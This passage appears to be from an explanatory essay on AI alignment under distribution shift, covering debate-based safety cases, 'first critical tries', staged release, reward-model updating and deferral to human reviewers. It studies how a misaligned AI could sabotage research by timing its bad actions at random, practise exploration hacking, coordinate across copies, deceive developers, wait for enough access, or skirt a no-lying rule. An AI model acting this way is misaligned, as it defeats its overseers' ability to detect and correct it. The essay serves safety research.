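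AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources before retraining changes their behaviour. Even then, Christiano warns, things can get worse in a thousand small steps that people don't understand. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a short research note, describes a harder case, in which a disaster has 100 preconditions that are each harmless alone. Christiano measures the harm of a decision by assuming that the system behaves well afterwards, so the whole disaster is attributed to the last step and none of it to the first 99. A developer could lower the stakes of each step by treating each precondition as a hundredth of the disaster, but would first have to recognize the preconditions.

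### A safety case that relies on continued training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and replaces one to two weeks of human labour in that time. It then sends out a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

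The developers train the agent through debate. One AI system argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a simulated human judge settles the points that remain. The hope is that judges can then reward correct answers that they couldn't have checked unaided. The safety case depends on four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
- Debaters who play that well give wrong answers only rarely.
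- Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the third claim, debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and the developers regularly retrain the agent with the same reward as before. They also use a specially trained checker to hold several debates about the final paper, which they discard unless it passes all of them.

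For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotage would still take some minimum number of bad actions. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, a run has about a one-in-nine-million chance of containing that many. But an agent that took ten bad actions in one run out of ten, and none in the others, would have the same average error rate and would sabotage a tenth of its runs. Resetting the datacentre wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could choose at random when to misbehave. Retraining would have to take effect before the run's tenth bad action, and it can respond only to errors that the debates detect.

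Buhl and colleagues discuss other weaknesses. Copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, and continued training might make the agent capable enough to do harm with fewer actions. The agent might also avoid trying good strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

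They also say that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If a few errors can cause great harm, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining after an error comes too late to prevent the harm. But a carefully confined early system might meet the assumption and do research that helps make later systems safe.

### When one failure may be decisive

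The case for invariance starts from failures that nobody can correct. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He separates safe inputs, where an AI has no real chance of escaping human control, from dangerous inputs, where it does. Developers can train and test freely only on safe inputs, because a failed test on a dangerous one could be the catastrophe they want to prevent. The difference between the two therefore has to stay out of the training data, which makes it an unseen direction.

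Carlsmith describes several complications in moving an AI from safe inputs to dangerous ones. Even on safe inputs, developers may be unable to recognize good behaviour, or to produce it when they can recognize it. The AI may deliberately mislead them, and they can't easily inspect its reasoning. They also can't test some relevant conditions, such as a much more intelligent version of the same AI. As an AI becomes more capable, more situations give it dangerous options, so fewer inputs are safe for testing. The first move to dangerous inputs has to succeed without being tested first, and so does each later move to new ones.

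*Generalization and caution agenda* likewise treats the shift from supervised to unsupervised conditions as critical, because a deceptive agent would start to misbehave at that point. *Anthropic & Dario's dream* concludes that there will be one critical leap at which people's assumptions and methods have to hold, which undermines any plan to learn from mistakes along the way.

In the break-even rule, *L* is enormous here and tests on safe inputs can't establish *p*. A goal that stays the same under every shift would remove the need to estimate either. But the lack of data that makes invariance desirable here also makes it hard to achieve, as in Kostin and colleagues' model. A developer can put zero weight on a feature known to be unreliable on dangerous inputs, but the rest of the system may still behave badly.

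Several replies accept that some first attempts will have to succeed but deny that this makes failure likely. Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that people who have to succeed the first time may still learn from failures where less is at stake. In the 2025 essay he adds that he can be confident a close friend wouldn't kill him, even if the friend has never had the chance, and that engineers landed people on the moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission. An AI also has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every conceivable one.

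A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that a new setting isn't automatically a reason to expect failure, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who predicts failure, on this view, has to say which differences matter. That is fair, but one obvious difference is that an AI, unlike the machine, might have a stake in its new setting, because it might notice that it could now succeed in seizing power. Carlsmith accepts that better opportunities may strengthen the incentive to seek power.

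*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to make the leap smaller. AI systems about as capable as people could build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and that successor could do the same, so no generation would have to align a system far beyond its own abilities. The weakness is that the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If there are 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the whole chain has an 82% chance. At 99.9% per step, it has a 98% chance.

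These replies are good reasons to think failure is less likely than the pessimists believe. But they don't show that its probability is below something like 0.01%, and we would need that kind of assurance when failure could mean a decisive loss.

### Invariance where failure is costly

Most deployments involve both cheap and costly errors, so a developer can combine the two approaches. Each combination depends on detecting something in time.

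| Policy | What the developer must detect | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Selective invariance | Where a failure would be costly | Before the system acts |
| Staged release | Failures at the current stage | Before the next stage begins |
| Updating the reward model | A lasting change in what people want | Before the policy exploits the outdated scores |
| Deferring to people | That a case is unfamiliar | Before the system acts |

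Under selective invariance, the developer gives up the proxy only where it could do serious harm. Suppose 1% of the pairs in the invented example concern medical questions. Ignoring length in those pairs alone would reduce overall accuracy by 0.12 points instead of 12. But the company has to recognize the medical questions. If it misses one in twenty, the answers to those questions still get the bonus for length.

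Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) gives a reason to think this approach could work for learned goals. He imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the AI's task were to optimize the world in line with its values, the difference could be disastrous. But if schmonesty only has to make the AI reject dangerous lies, it is good enough as long as it rules out the ones the AI actually has a chance to tell. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing unfamiliar pictures of cats, which requires a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible.

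The comparison with classifying cat pictures is weaker when the AI is also pursuing an ambitious goal, because the goal gives it a reason to get around the restriction. An agent that has to make money without lying, for example, has an incentive to find something just as harmful that doesn't quite count as a lie. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, and also the problem of how strong to make the restriction. If it is too weak, the agent will override it when enough is at stake, but too strong a restriction may make the agent too cautious to be useful. A commenter on the essay also doubts that current training methods would make an AI internalize such restrictions deeply. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs whose motives nobody understands.

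### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer expands a system's use step by step and stops if something goes wrong. Suppose a system fails once per 1,000 tasks. Releasing it for a million tasks at once would cause about 1,000 failures. If the developer instead allowed 100 tasks, then 1,000, then 10,000 and so on, and stopped after any stage with a failure, the expected total would be about four failures.

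Small steps also keep each shift closer to the data already collected. In the first worked example of anchor regression, a sudden shift of 10 raises the squared error of the least-squares predictor by 44.4. If the same shift came in ten steps of 1 and the developer used new labels to correct the average error after each step, the increase would never exceed 0.44. Each step would also be well below the break-even shift.

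For capable AI, Carlsmith suggests increasing an AI's intelligence only in settings where it has no dangerous options, then testing it extensively at that level before giving it more important work. In another case he describes, developers review a random sample of an AI's work, and the AI can't tell which cases are in the sample. The unreviewed cases then come from the same distribution as the reviewed ones. This removes the shift between reviewed inputs and dangerous ones, but detection can still be slow. If developers review 1% of cases, an AI that occasionally misbehaves at random would on average do so 99 times before reviewers caught it.

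Staged release fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. It also gives little protection against a failure that occurs only at full scale, or against an AI that waits to misbehave until it has enough access to succeed. The early stages would then show no problems, and the developer would take this as a reason to continue.

### Updating on new preferences

If people's preferences change, the developer can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, but small changes take much more data to detect than large ones. Suppose a reward model normally agrees with raters 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about 110 new comparisons. Detecting a fall to 78% takes about 2,500. Until the developer detects the change and retrains the reward model, the policy keeps training on outdated scores.

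Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid the delay. They call retraining for every new group costly and slow, and propose a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices, without further training. But they prove that when their simplified transformer is given only which answer the person chose, its predictions can remain biased however many choices it is given.

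An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the two answers in each pair differ by one unit of some quality, and a person gives that quality a weight θ. The transformer summarizes the person's choices by an average that approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a person with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a second person with θ = 4. The second person's weight is four times as large, but their average is only about twice as large. The transformer estimates each weight by multiplying the average by a fixed number. If that number is right for the first person, the transformer gives the second a weight of about 2.1 and predicts that they will choose the better answer 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

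Sun and colleagues present this as a basic limit of yes-or-no comparisons. In their model, the limit seems to come from the transformer instead, because an ordinary logistic regression fitted to enough of the same person's choices would recover the right weights. They propose recording how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They report that using these times removes the bias in theory and makes predictions more robust in experiments on synthetic and real data.

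No updating method can establish whether the new preferences should be followed. Some changes of mind are only noise, like many of those in Keswani and colleagues' kidney survey. The system itself may cause others, as when a recommender changes its users' interests. A reward model that adopts those new preferences would then reward the system for creating them.

### Deferring to people

The developer can also have the system hand unfamiliar cases to a person, as Shah and colleagues suggest for ambiguous goals. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the safe ones. People would have to review about 10,100 cases. At ten minutes each, that would take one person roughly a working year, an expense a company could easily justify if a single failure cost 100,000,000. But the detector would still miss five dangerous cases. Fewer than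 one in 100 of the flagged cases would be dangerous, so reviewers might come to approve them out of habit.

A detector that checks inputs one at a time would probably also miss a small shift that affects every input, as in the earlier example of an unseen direction. Averaging 100 inputs would reveal the shift, but by then the system would have acted on most of them.

Even when the detector works, the reviewer may not know the right answer. A case that is unfamiliar to the system may be just as unfamiliar to the reviewer, and a superhuman system's plan may be too complicated for anyone to check in ten minutes. The safest decision is then often to refuse, which loses the benefit of doing the task. If refusing is also harmful, as it could be in an emergency, deferring to the reviewer provides no safe default.
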